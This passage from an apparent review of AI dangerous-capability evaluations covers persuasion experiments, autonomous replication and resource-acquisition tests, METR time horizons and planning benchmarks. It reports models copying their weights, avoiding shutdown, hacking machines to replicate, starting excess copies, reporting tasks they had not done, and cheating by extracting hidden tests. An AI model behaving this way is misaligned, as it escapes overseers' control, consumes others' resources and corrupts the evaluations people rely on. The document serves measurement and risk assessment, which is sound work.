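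The participants were also volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the 2025 experiments they could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so they weren't continuing only for the money. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life. If few would, a laboratory effect of 14 points is weak evidence of how much chatbots could sway an election. The experts may also have been at a disadvantage. Canvassers normally work face to face, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. Every persuader was a stranger, so the results don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

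Models were least accurate in the settings that made them most persuasive. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated checker rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to argue from information and 78 percent under other prompts. With all the most persuasive settings combined, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

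False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a developer could, in principle, build a model that is both persuasive and honest. But listeners won't hold developers to that standard. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

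### Readings a regulator could repeat

A regulator tracking persuasion would need new participants for each measurement, and many of them, because it would be looking for small differences. The comparison with canvassers, designed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, had a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. An experiment with 19,812 participants and four models could distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-4.5, whose effects differed by 1.25 points. Several thousand conversations per model therefore seems a reasonable target.

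That is affordable. At £12 an hour, the rate used in the 2026 experiments, participants' pay for 4,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £11,000, before fees and survey time. Delay is a bigger problem than money. In the single-message study, collecting data on 24 models took over five weeks, after the researchers had designed the study and obtained ethical approval. A regulator could keep the approval, software and questions ready so that only the model changes.

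Pooling existing experiments is a poor substitute for running a series of repeated tests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, but it had only three to five studies of each, all with different designs. A series would have to keep the issues, recruitment and wording the same. It should also retest one old open model every time, because any change in that model's score would come from the participants rather than the technology.

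Each new model needs at least two scores, one with a plain instruction to persuade and one with the strongest prompt and reply selection testers can manage. Major updates to existing models need scores too, given what happened with GPT-4o. The regulator should publish the effect in points, with its margin of error, beside the share of accurate claims. Publishing a verdict of "above human level" would bring back the artificial jump. A fixed set of campaign advertisements would be a cheaper human comparison than canvassers, who cost £140 an hour and improve with practice. A smaller follow-up after several months would show whether newer models' effects last longer.

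Between these readings, software could count the checkable claims a model makes in conversation with a scripted partner. This needs no human subjects, so a developer could do it during training. But the count is only a proxy for persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, it accounted for 75 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion among commercially finished models but only 44 percent across all conditions. It would also miss a model that persuaded in some other way, such as by winning a lonely user's trust over several months.

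## Autonomous replication and resource acquisition

Autonomous replication means that an AI system gets copies of itself running on new computers, and keeps them running, without human help. To do this, the system must obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own *weights* (the files that contain its trained parameters), start a working copy on another machine, and keep that copy going when somebody tries to shut it down. If it fails at any of these steps, no copy survives, even if a tester gives it partial credit for the others. Persuasion is different because a model does a little harm with each person it convinces, so the harm grows with the ability.

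### The 2023 tests

In 2023, ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, tested language-model agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) defines this as an agent's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve copies of itself, and change strategies when one fails. The definition leaves out stealing the model's weights from the developer, so that the measure of risk would still hold if a person had already leaked or stolen them.

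The researchers built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, ranging from finding a password on a computer to tricking a student (who had consented) into giving up a university login. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts, all on four of the simplest tasks. On the harder ones, they repeated failed commands, invented results and lost track of their own situation. One agent had to make sure its own software would always restart, but issued a command that would have shut the software down if the test had not used a stand-in.

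Kinniment and colleagues designed every task to be easier than real replication, so consistent failure was good evidence that these agents were far from being able to replicate. They also supplied account logins for most tasks. Agents often failed to open accounts, and without the logins this one weakness would have blocked many tasks, whose scores would then have jumped together as soon as a new model could open accounts.

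The researchers were much less confident about the next generation of models. They wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about a model with 100 times the effective compute, unless someone also tested it during training. They knew of no evidence that scores on such tests improve continuously with scale. Further fine-tuning was also a concern, because the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version.

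### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the steps separately and in much more detail. It has 20 families of tasks, grouped under four abilities. The Institute gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. All the tasks run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

| Ability | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
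|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider; pass an identity check | Good at buying computing power and handling cryptocurrency; complete failure on the identity check |
| Obtaining the weights | Copy a model's files out past security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto computers | Set up a copy that can then copy itself | Weak |
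| Persistence | Build a system that controls a network of machines | Weak, above all at robust set-ups built from scratch |

The Institute tested seven models and scored them by *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine if only the hardest version of each counts. This measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts has a pass@10 of about 52 percent (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The leniency makes sense for testing whether a model can ever do something, but a model can retry a failed purchase more easily than a theft of weights that has set off an alarm.

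The Institute reasons that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could. Its reasoning assumes that the model would take the route the Institute had in mind. A model that fails the identity check will struggle to open a bank account, but it might find a human accomplice, or break into a computer instead of renting one. Some low scores were also hard to interpret because models sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not started, or identified the setting as simulated and refused to continue.

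In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later steps. The Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a system has to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. Its shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

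The 60 percent figure is easy to misread because it averages abilities that a system needs in combination. A model that always passed seven of the 11 families and never passed the other four would average 64 percent, but it would never produce a lasting copy if those four were essential.

### Copies made with the files supplied

Before RepliBench appeared, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that models could already copy themselves. OpenAI and Google had tested some of their own leading models and rated the risk as low. The Fudan researchers used two weaker models whose weights anyone can download, and told each one to replicate itself on the computer it was already running on. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with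 72 billion, succeeded in nine.

The set-up had already completed most of the steps in the chain. The system started in a folder that contained its own weights and code, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. It still had to work out how the parts fitted together and start a second copy. This was not trivial, and some runs took over 30 steps. In three trials Llama failed to find a way to do it, and in some failed trials it started a dummy program instead of the model. The paper also describes a system that copied itself to avoid being shut down. The model was following an instruction, because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate.

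In a second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They tested 32 models ten times each, asking them to copy themselves into a separate container, which behaves like another machine. Eleven models succeeded at least once, meaning the copy was running and answered a greeting. The models had to find and install software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. But they again had their own weights and code, along with scripts for starting the model, a login key in the instructions, and a target with a suitable processor. The researchers count logging in with the supplied key as "resource acquisition".

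The two papers are good evidence that open models from 2024 could start a working copy of themselves when they had the necessary components and somewhere to install them. This is a necessary step in autonomous replication, and stronger models fell short on it in RepliBench, which used more demanding tasks. Both papers also report runs in which a system avoided being shut down. Neither provides evidence on whether models can earn money or get past serious security, so whether the "red line" claim holds depends on how many of the steps in autonomous replication the line is meant to include.

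Pan and colleagues argue that the companies had failed to draw out what their models could do. The Fudan researchers used their own agent software, which made the model plan three steps ahead and write down what it was missing. Better elicitation may well explain part of the difference, but the researchers also changed the models and the task, so their results can't show how much.

### When the last weak link improves

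A system's chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of its chances of completing each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones. This is the exact-match formula p^L extended to steps of unequal difficulty. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so while the chance of completing one step stays near zero, progress on the others barely changes the final result. When that chance improves, the earlier progress shows all at once.

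Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, supply numbers for this. The researchers, from the group Palisade Research, had agents take control of a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions, all in one continuous run. They recorded how far each run got. Three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus did as follows, with each row giving the share of runs that completed a step among those that reached it:

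| Step | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Find the model files | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the weights across | 23% | 86% | 100% |
| Start the model | 50% | 81% | 97% |
| Get an answer from the copy | 50% | 23% | 85% |
| **Whole chain** | **6%** | **16%** | **81%** |
| Plain average of the five steps | 64% | 78% | 96% |

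Opus 4.5 was almost four times as good as Opus 4 at copying the weights, but this gain hardly showed in the overall success rate because Opus 4.5 completed the last step only 23 percent of the time. Opus 4 had completed it 50 percent of the time, but only four of its runs got that far, so the apparent fall may be chance. The last step then improved too, and the overall success rate rose fivefold in three months. That improvement alone would have raised Opus 4.5's overall rate from 16 percent to about 60, while perfecting every other step would have raised it only to 23.

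The average in the bottom row is roughly the kind of figure the Institute publishes for RepliBench. It rose from 64 to 78 to 96 percent, which was little help in predicting how the whole chain would perform. The separate rows were much more informative. Opus 4.5 scored high on every step except the last, where it scored 23 percent. Those scores were enough to predict that fixing the last step would make most runs succeed, but not when that would happen.

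OpenAI's models appeared to improve even more abruptly. GPT-5 completed the chain in none of 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of 85, so the true rate for GPT-5.1 is below about 3.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. GPT-5.4, released four months later, completed it in 33 percent. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. Excluding refusals is right for a test of ability, but it makes the rates a poor guide to what the model would do for an ordinary user.

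Air and colleagues report that when open models failed late in the process, it was usually because the agent had filled its context window or the file transfer had timed out. Better agent software might fix both problems without a new model. The hardest step also depends on how an agent tries to replicate. The Palisade agents took over a computer instead of renting one, so they never faced the identity check that had defeated every model in RepliBench. Obtaining a model's weights is hardly an obstacle when they are already public, and some agents downloaded them without prompting instead of copying them from the first machine.

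### From one copy to many

The test was still far easier than real-world replication. Claude and the GPT models copied an open Qwen model because they have no access to their own weights. Each target machine had one simple flaw and no further defences, stored its own login details where the agent could find them, and had processors that could run the copy. Air and colleagues also gave the agents each target's address. They think the most likely bottleneck is finding such machines on the internet, which they did not test.

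Researchers tested whether a model's copies could also copy themselves. One open model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, spread from its first machine to three others in under three hours after a single instruction. The researchers had prepared every target machine in advance and stopped the experiment at that point.

As in an epidemic, the number of copies of a model grows only if each one makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6 percent, each copy must make at least 17 attempts to pass that threshold. At 33 percent, it must make four. A modest improvement in reliability, or a slower response from defenders, could therefore cause the number of copies to grow instead of shrink, even if the model gains no new ability.

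Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, which draws on interviews with outside experts, presents the result more as a sign of where AI hacking tools are heading than as a case of AI escaping human control. That seems fair, because people chose the target and gave the order in the experiment.

However, the target may not need to be a powerful server. In October 2026, Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* described research by Anthropic on whether models could spread to other vulnerable devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps, but again the main difficulty was completing the full sequence. Stronger models such as GLM-5.2 completed it in simplified tests, particularly on poorly secured household devices. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the shortage of suitable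 servers will offer less protection than Air and colleagues expected.

### Earning money and controlling resources

A self-supporting AI system would need a steady income. On RepliBench, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but earning steadily is a different skill. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests something closer to it by putting an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is easy, but performance often got worse over long runs, so the difficulty lay in keeping the business going. According to the paper, the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources have harmful uses as well as helpful ones.

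Tests of this kind have become more common. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a successor, Vending-Bench 2, that covers a simulated year, and an "Arena" version in which several agents each run a vending machine and compete. Other tests cover online shops and a supermarket. Most score the agent mainly by its final financial result. This has an advantage over pass-or-fail marking because a regulator can track gradual increases. But *AutoVend* points out that the final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and newer tests also record progress during the run or trace profits and losses to particular decisions.

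For replication, the level that matters on this scale is break-even. Air and colleagues put the rent of a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, and the combined rent of the two stronger processors their largest model needs at $5 to $8 an hour. A copy on rented hardware would therefore have to clear about $24 to $48 a day to run a smaller model, or $120 to $192 to run the largest. Even if an agent's earnings rise gradually, it stops needing a sponsor once they pass that level. Simulated profits could show how fast models are approaching break-even, but they can't establish that a model has reached it, since real customers, competitors and banks are harder to deal with than simulated ones.

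None of this shows whether a model would seek resources without being asked to. Tests of ability often give the model that goal. Kinniment and colleagues told one of their agents that its ultimate goal was to control as many resources as possible, and when an agent refused a task, they rewrote the refusal as agreement.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied models' tendency to replicate rather than their ability to do so. They put 21 models in charge of an online service that had too many users and let them decide how many extra copies to run. Starting a copy took one standard command, so almost any model could do it. They measured the *overuse rate*, the share of trials in which a model started more copies than the job needed. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4 both restored the service in all ten trials, so a test of ability would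 have given them the same score. But Qwen started too many copies every time, 66 in total, while Claude started two per trial and never too many.

A low overuse rate can hide a bad outcome. GPT-4o overshot in one of ten trials, but it started 38 copies overall, which implies about 20 in that one run. In other trials, where the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started no copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 still started as many as the job required.

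More than half of the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. That label is too strong for this experiment, because the task required extra copies and a model that starts six when two would do may simply be careless. Careless overuse can still use up resources, though, and the overuse rate measures it well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version of the experiment, in which an automatic process keeps shrinking the agent's service to reclaim resources.

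Models have mostly tried to copy their weights elsewhere after a specific trigger. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after fine-tuning on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that fine-tuning. In its 2025 tests, the Institute saw no model spontaneously try to replicate itself. By August 2026, however, it had seen a model try to install malicious software and invent fake identities without being specifically told to, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

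### Evidence across model sizes

Nearly all these trends compare successive releases, which differ in much more than size, so the rise from 6 to 81 percent can't show how much scale contributed. A few comparisons across model sizes exist.

In the second Fudan paper, Pan and colleagues write that the success rate for self-replication rose from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. Those figures must come from different model families, because only Mistral had models with 123 billion parameters, and it had none with 14 billion. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in three of ten trials and the 32-billion-parameter model in seven. If the two were equally capable, a gap that wide would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

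Differences between models are clearer when they get partial credit for each step they complete. On average, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 completed about three and a half times as many steps as the 8-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.3 completed 32 percent more steps than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the same number of parameters.

The Fudan researchers also report that no system replicated unless its model averaged over 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, and they describe the ability as emerging above that score. This is weak evidence of a sharp boundary because each model had only ten trials. A model that replicates 5 percent of the time would fail all ten in 60 percent of cases.

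Zhang and colleagues tested whether two sizes of Qwen3 would start too many copies. When the models reasoned before acting, the 8-billion-parameter model did so in five of ten trials and the 32-billion-parameter model in eight. Without reasoning, they did so in seven and ten trials, respectively. The larger model may be more likely to start too many copies, but ten trials are too few to establish this, and testing only two sizes can't show whether the behavior increases suddenly or gradually with model size.

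The open models that Air and colleagues tested include two sizes from each of two Qwen generations. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters completed the chain in nine of 47 runs, and the 35-billion version in none of 25. The two used different agent software, so size may not fully explain the difference. The next generation, Qwen3.6, completed it in four of 31 runs with 35 billion parameters and in 16 of 48 with 27 billion. The difference between the 27-billion and 122-billion models' results could be due to chance. Total parameter count is also a poor measure here, because the largest model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token.

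None of these comparisons keeps the training method and agent software fixed across more than a few model sizes. Testing a family of open models, with the same further training at every size and a few hundred attempts at each step, would show whether the success rate on any single step rises abruptly with scale or only the product of those rates does.

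## Long tasks and planning

An AI system needs to complete long tasks without help if it is to copy itself from machine to machine, break into a company's network or run a research project. METR, the group behind the 2023 replication tests, measures this ability by *time horizon*. This is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure for the best models has risen fairly steadily for years, but METR's method can hide jumps on individual tasks, and a handful of results can now change the figure substantially.

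### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It timed contractors with about five years' experience on average on most of the tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

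Each model, equipped with tools, then tries every task, usually six to eight times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same function as in the hinted scaling laws, which equals one half at zero. The fit finds the values of h and β for each model. On a task of length h, the difference in the brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the *80% time horizon*:

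80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon works out at only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The fitted curve then runs as follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 |
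|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

This curve is very flat, with the model's success rate falling by only 10 percentage points from 12-hour to 24-hour tasks. A modest gain in score can therefore look like a large gain in time horizon. At that slope, a success rate 5 points higher on the long tasks would lengthen the horizon by about 40 percent, to nearly 17 hours.

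The horizon describes an amount of human labour, according to one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026). People often mistake it for how long an AI system can work unattended, but agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The labour must also belong to a single connected task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

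### Three and a half minutes to a working week

The table below shows METR's results for some of the leading models since 2023. The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
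| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimated doubling time of the time horizon depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward. Starting in 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on the new ones. Starting in 2024, it is 109 and 89 days. Over a year, a 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by less than four, while an 89-day doubling time multiplies it by about 17.

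The new tasks also changed models' scores, even though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's score rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Both changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

Then in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the January figures in the table are somewhat too high for the newest models.

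METR has since published a further update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on METR's tests of public models, which bear on how far AI could speed up its own development. The update adds tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a changed set of tasks, so they aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

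The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reran METR's calculations without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If all the human times were off by the same factor, as large as the usual difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. This could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, but the analyst lacked the data to check.

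### Few tasks at the top

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, which is why METR labels results above 16 hours unreliable.

Better performance can then produce a shorter estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

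A few tasks can also strongly affect a model's estimated horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public, most models' horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes because it had scored highly on the five tasks METR took from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorising. METR therefore regards the drop mainly as an illustration of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

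The human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of its own estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimates. Correcting for that might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, although METR stresses how uncertain the correction is. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction, because METR counts only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

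These corrections are too small to erase the increase from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, but they matter for judging whether this year's model has passed a threshold such as eight hours.

They also leave aside how closely the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear pass marks, and its own follow-up research found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is huge, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, AI handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustment for faulty instructions and tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that the equivalent METR-style horizon is 33 to 41 times as long.

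Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times contractors who start a task without context, like a new hire, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a large gap, a factor of three or four, so a 12-hour horizon is not equivalent to 12 hours of a particular employee's job.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating

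METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

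METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The model and its outputs are the same in every row. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may hide an ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks and made the interval too wide to be useful.

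METR endorsed none of these figures. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not believe Sol met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This judgement was sensible given that the main measurement had failed, but a long-term trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in capability, because a jump would by definition depart from the trend.

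### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute tests long-horizon ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Testers can count the steps an agent completes or record only whether it finishes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished in six of ten.

If only completed attacks are counted, the ability appeared with Mythos Preview, and completions then doubled. But an earlier model had already got halfway through the attack when measured by the number of steps.

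The exact-match formula, p^L, gives a way to compare the two pictures. Suppose every step has the same independent chance of success and an attempt ends at the first failure. To finish a 32-step task three times in ten, a model needs 96.3 percent reliability per step, since 0.963^32 is about 0.3. To finish six times in ten, it needs 98.4 percent. To complete an average of 16 steps, it needs 95.3 percent.

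| Reliability per step | Steps completed, on average | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 95.3% (fits Opus 4.6's average) | 16 | 22% |
| 96.3% (fits Mythos Preview's finishes) | 18 | 30% |
| 98.4% (fits the later version's finishes) | 25 | 60% |

On these assumptions, each model was a little more reliable than the one before, with no great leap. Because the chain was long, a gain of about two percentage points per step doubled the number of completed attacks. The later version of Mythos Preview failed less than half as often per step as the first.

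But the samples are too small to support strong conclusions. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as wide as three against six would still appear more than one time in three.

The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. It implies a completion rate of 22 percent, but an average of 16 steps fits other rates too. The rate would be zero if every attempt got stuck at the seventeenth step, and 50 percent if half the attempts failed immediately and the rest finished. If Opus 4.6 made ten attempts and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one finishing would have been about 90 percent. None finished, which hints at a bottleneck, as in Palisade Research's replication tests, where one weak step held back the whole chain.

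Steps in an attack differ greatly in difficulty, and the outcome of one affects the next. An agent that misunderstands the network early on may waste all its later effort, while one that finds an administrator's password may be able to skip some steps. An agent can also notice a mistake and try again, which makes a chain of steps more reliable than the individual steps would suggest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Its companion post, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

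METR's curves can also be used to check whether a model's risk of failure is the same in every minute of work. If it were, the model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but the fitted value is about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR's recalculation without failures on short tasks gives a little over two hours, which is still less than a third of the recalculated 50% horizon of nine hours. The model fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant risk per minute would predict. Its success depends partly on whether a task includes something it can't do, which some short tasks do and some long ones don't.

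### Planning with blocks

The tests above mix planning with programming and hacking, but researchers in *classical planning* test planning separately. They give a model a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, each with conditions and effects, and ask for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the standard puzzle, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program checks the plan, and one illegal move makes the whole plan wrong.

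In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and co-authors built a benchmark, PlanBench, from puzzles of this kind. It includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, so a model can't rely on training text about stacking blocks.

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on these puzzles in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The best ordinary language model on plain Blocksworld, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the problems, and no ordinary model solved more than 5 percent of the disguised ones. o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones.

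Of the results on planning, this one has the best claim to be called a jump. All-or-nothing marking exaggerated the rise but can't fully explain it. For a plan of eight moves, a rise from 5 to 53 percent would mean that reliability per move rose from about 69 to 92 percent.

The cause was mainly a new way of training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach o1-preview to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so outsiders cannot rule out that scale also contributed. But the smaller o1-mini also beat every ordinary model on the disguised puzzles, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama. A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores of ever larger ordinary models would have missed the change.

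o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the shorter plain Blocksworld problems, which took about eight moves each, but fewer than a quarter of those that needed 20 to 40 moves. If each move had the same, independent chance of being correct, the first score would imply a success rate of around 90 percent even on 40-move problems. That prediction is far too high, perhaps because longer problems also have more blocks to keep track of.

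A year later, the gap between language models and specialised planning software had narrowed. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA. All three models did worse on disguised versions, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models.

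Conventional planning programs have been able to solve small Blocksworld problems in a fraction of a second for many years. A weak language model with access to one could therefore have passed PlanBench's Blocksworld test, provided it could state the problem correctly. PlanBench measures what models can work out unaided, but what a model can do with such tools may matter more to a regulator.

### Jumps by task, by model and over time

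On individual tasks, long-horizon ability often changes abruptly. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on the original set. GPT-5 consistently passed about a third of them, consistently failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of passing each task, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

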